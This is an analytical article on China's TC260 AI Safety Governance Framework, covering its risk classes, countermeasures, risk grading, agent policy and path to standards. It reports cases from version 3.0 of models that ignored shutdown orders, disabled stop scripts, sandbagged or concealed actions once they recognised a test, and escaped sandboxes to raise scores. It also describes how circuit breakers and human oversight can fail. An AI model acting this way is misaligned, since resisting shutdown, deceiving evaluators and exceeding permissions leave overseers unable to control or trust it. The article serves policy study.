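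The new text also says that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" summarises reported cases. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. In further cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolated environments and into real computer systems.

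TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no models or companies, so readers cannot tell from the box how serious each one was. All of them could arise from a model pursuing an ordinary goal too persistently, without the self-awareness or desire for power that featured so heavily in the earlier versions. The box also points to a problem for regulators, since a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test and change its behaviour.

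Loss of control now appears in all three classes. Disobedient models are an inherent risk, agents that launch their own cyberattacks are an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. In its 2024 principles, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, it had added risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also calls for research into common rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

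### Extreme risks and political content

Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar who helped draft TC260-003, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In a commentary that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong writes that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gives weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Both were already in version 1.0, so Hong overstates what was new. Hong's view of their importance is better supported, because uncontrollable AI went from the last item on a list to the subject of a governing principle. In another commentary, Hong writes that this principle should guard against runaway AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

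Sheehan and Singer agree that the attention to extreme risks is significant, but they expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the top priority. They argue that it has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. The history of TC260-003 supports their view, since its warning about deception and self-copying was not carried over into the national standard.

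The two readings are compatible, since Hong describes what policymakers consider, while Sheehan and Singer describe what those policymakers have made compulsory. The evidence is mixed on whether concern about extreme risks will lead to binding rules. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the day after version 3.0 came out, likewise found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

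However, Chinese institutions have begun to test for these dangers. AI Safety in China reported that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. It had previously covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The CAC's proposed mandatory standard for agents will be a better indication of its priorities, because the drafters will have to decide whether to include the behaviour in version 3.0's box or deal mainly with permissions, data and content.

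## What does the Framework ask for, and does anyone have to follow it?

TC260 recommends technical remedies for AI risks, policies for the government, and safety guidelines for everyone from the engineers who train a model to the people who use it. It calls for stricter precautions where the risk is greater. The Framework is guidance, so companies do not have to follow it. But TC260 also writes China's AI standards, and some subjects in the Framework already have standards or have them in development.

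TC260 opens version 3.0 by ranking the promotion of AI innovation first, while calling risk prevention the starting point and aim of governance. It then sets out five principles. First, regulators should leave room for mistakes but act promptly against serious dangers. Second, they should grade risks and keep adjusting their measures as the technology changes. Third, developers, service providers and users should each have clear responsibilities. The fourth principle is international cooperation, partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The fifth calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to address loss of control, especially of agents.

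### Remedies for particular risks

The technical countermeasures follow the same three classes as the risks, so a developer can look up a risk in one chapter and its remedies in the next. Many of the remedies are ordinary engineering. Geopolitechs lists several from version 2.0, including making models easier to explain, watermarking generated content, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it.

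For loss of control, version 2.0 combines a rule about decisions with an emergency stop. Under the rule, the first in TC260's appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, humans should control the critical stages of a system so that they "retain the final decision-making authority", in the wording Sheehan and Singer quote. The emergency stop is for "extreme situations" and consists of "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker usually cuts a system off automatically when it crosses a preset limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once.

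Suppose an AI agent called Willow reads patients' records in 300 hospitals and proposes the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. Under the first rule, medical staff could always overrule Willow. A circuit breaker might cut it off if it began opening records from unrelated departments, and each hospital could also switch it off by hand.

These measures work only if Willow cannot interfere with them. Version 3.0's box on unexpected behaviour includes models that changed or disabled the script meant to stop them. The switch therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit, and someone has to notice in time that it is needed. Human authority can also weaken in practice, since a nurse who approves hundreds of Willow's proposals a day may stop checking them.

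Version 2.0 also tackles weapons knowledge at an earlier stage, with a countermeasure to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This is a sensible start, because a model that has never seen instructions for making a weapon is less likely to reproduce them. But much of the relevant knowledge is also ordinary chemistry and biology, so developers have to decide how much they can remove before the model becomes worse at legitimate science. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from looking up documents while it answers, which is the second route TC260 describes, so developers would have to control the search tool or the answers as well.

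Version 2.0's remedy for open-weight models is weaker. Sheehan and Singer call it "unsatisfying" because it is little more than a recommendation that developers better assess how flaws spread from foundation models and open models to other products. Such an assessment could find a defect Willow inherited from its base model, but it would not stop a criminal from training a sound model to do harm, which is the other danger TC260 raises.

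Version 3.0 seems to go further. In the CCTV News interview with Wen Yuheng, the interviewer said it names prohibited conduct when downloading and using open models. That could help companies decide what their staff may do, but it is unlikely to deter criminals, who can ignore guidance just as they can ignore a licence agreement.

### Guidelines and testing

In version 1.0, TC260 gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users. A year later, in version 2.0, it rearranged the guidelines into four stages, with more than 30 measures in all. Version 3.0 keeps the same stages. The examples in the table are from version 2.0.

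| Stage | Who mainly acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Model developers | Keep a way to return to an earlier version |
| Building and deployment | Companies that build or install applications | Check third-party tools for vulnerabilities |
| Operation | Service operators | Keep logs and watermark output |
| Use | Organisations and individuals | Avoid entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much |

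Arranging the advice this way makes companies less likely to miss a problem because each assumes another is handling it. If one company trained Willow's model, another connected it to hospital databases and a third runs the service, each can see which precautions apply to its own stage. SESEC gives a similar reason for the change and adds that it matches how companies develop products.

The governance measures are largely tasks for the government and industry bodies. In Version 2.0, they include ethics reviews, shared databases of risks, ways to trace AI-generated content, and better security for open-source software and supply chains. TC260 also wants complaint channels for the public.

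Sheehan and Singer single out another of version 2.0's proposals, a national system for assessing AI safety. They think China will need good tests if it wants safe frontier models without heavy regulation, but they consider the science of testing immature everywhere and China's system for frontier risks behind that of the United States. For version 3.0, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News about a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Li also said that testers should change the content and settings of their tests as the technology develops, and run emergency tests when necessary.

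Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to write version 3.0, was more critical in the same report. Besides the missing tests for poisoned data and backdoors, Wang said that China lacks routine professional tests of safety guardrails, the mechanisms that block harmful inputs or outputs, and that its specific rules and technical tools are too weak where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. The lack of routine guardrail tests is a serious problem because it leaves third parties and regulators with little to check a company's own assessment against.

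### Grading a system by risk

The Framework's precautions are supposed to depend on how risky a system is. Version 1.0 only mentioned the idea of grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 named three factors: what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. It also named five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and includes a separate appendix on grading.

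Willow would score high on at least two of them. Its use is sensitive, because a patient who waits too long could die. It works in 300 hospitals, so one faulty update could affect thousands of people on the same day. Its level of intelligence is harder to judge, because it can read records and plan, but it only makes proposals and cannot order treatment.

Two honest assessors could reasonably disagree about whether Willow's risk is "considerable" or "major", because the scheme that SESEC describes has no numerical cut-offs between the levels and no formula for combining the factors. A version of Willow that used the same model but only booked routine appointments at a single clinic would probably be low or moderate risk. This is a useful feature of the scheme, since grading the model alone would miss the difference.

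TC260 leaves the details to each sector's regulators and asks them to adapt the grades to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Health regulators may be better placed than TC260 to say how dangerous a badly ordered queue is, but until they do, a company can largely choose its own grade.

### What version 3.0 adds

The two main additions in version 3.0 are an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes. The agent appendix takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text and is longer than the chapter on technical countermeasures, which covers all kinds of AI.

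A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually on a small scale and with some rules relaxed. TC260 wants sandboxes to be flexible, dynamic and controllable. According to Li Yangchun, sandboxes give developers room to make mistakes and correct them. Willow, for example, might start in two hospitals, with doctors checking every proposal, and expand only if the trial went well. Such a trial would reveal mistakes that laboratory tests miss, though perhaps not behaviour that appears only once supervision ends.

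Four months earlier, on 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued a joint policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The policy promotes agents in science, industry and public services but calls for clear limits on what they may decide.

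It distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make alone. For Willow, the first group might include the final order of patients, the second the transfer of a record to another hospital, and the third a reminder about a routine appointment. Users must be able to know what an agent decides by itself and must be able to make the final decision. This is close to the first principle for trustworthy AI but easier to apply, because a developer can sort an agent's actions into the three groups before launch.

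The policy and the Framework also cover many of the same technical risks. The three government bodies call for research into permission management, attack detection and protection against data poisoning, and they call for warnings about insecure components in the supply chain. They want agents in important settings to leave verifiable records of their actions, possibly using blockchain. They also propose platforms for registering agents' digital identities and declaring their capabilities.

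The biggest difference is in the consequences. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Everyday office and entertainment agents would face lighter oversight through self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that host them. Geopolitechs expects medical agents to be among those that need strict testing and audits, so Willow probably could not rely on a voluntary self-assessment. The policy still needs detailed rules before this can work. Some may come from the mandatory standard for agent applications that the CAC has proposed, and the policy supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

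Loss of control gets less attention in the policy than in many American discussions of AI safety. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think the catastrophic scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. In reality, they argue, people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and shut it down. This argument is reasonable for agents that stay within their limits, but less convincing for the models described in version 3.0's box, which got around theirs. Hard limits may still be useful, but those cases show that developers have to test whether the limits work.

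### From guidance to standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which sets out the existing and future standards needed to put the Framework into practice.

The first clear result was TC260's mandatory standard on labels for AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer treat the labelling standards as evidence that the Framework leads to rules. This evidence is limited because the Interim Measures had already required labels on generated images and videos in 2023. The standard specified how companies should meet that existing duty, and TC260 might well have written it without the Framework.

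The grading standard is a better test, since the idea comes directly from the Framework. On 25 September 2025, ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. The project is numbered 20260951-T-469, and the T means the standard will be recommended, not mandatory. Its last documented status, from April 2026, is "under drafting". TC260 also released a draft practice guide on AI applications in January 2026.

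Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, an association of security companies, told CCTV News that industry bodies can collect case studies, pass on information about incidents, and develop their own standards, some of which may later become national ones.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary, and Sheehan and Singer describe both documents as guidance that can inform later rules. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States. TC260's direct link to the CAC makes that plausible, although the grading standard shows that a standard started quickly may not be finished quickly.

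### Readers at home and abroad

How much the Framework matters in China depends partly on whom TC260 wrote it for. If it is mainly diplomacy, its warnings are unlikely to shape Chinese regulation. There are some signs that it is mainly diplomacy. All three versions have an official English text, and TC260 presents them as a way to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Hong Yanqing told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and offered a Chinese solution for global governance. Li Yangchun makes a similar case for version 3.0, stressing help for developing countries.

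Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They point out that it was released during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than a week later at the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. The standards that followed are stronger evidence than the timing. The government was recruiting drafters for a Chinese grading standard ten days later, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to impress foreigners. The detailed guidelines for operators would also be of limited use to diplomats.

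Chinese companies have to consider how regulators will use the text before the standards are ready. Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that version 3.0 is not compulsory but is a "ruler" against which regulators can measure a company. Wen added that following it will also earn companies more trust from customers.

That is plausible, since the CAC guided the drafting and its officials know the document well. But Wen gave no example of a regulator using it this way, and it would be a less precise measure than TC260-003, which sets sample sizes and pass rates and is part of the filing procedure. An inspector could ask whether the company behind Willow had considered a circuit breaker, and the lack of one might count against the company after an accident. However, the inspector could not fine the company just for departing from the Framework, and would need to find a breach of a law or a mandatory standard.
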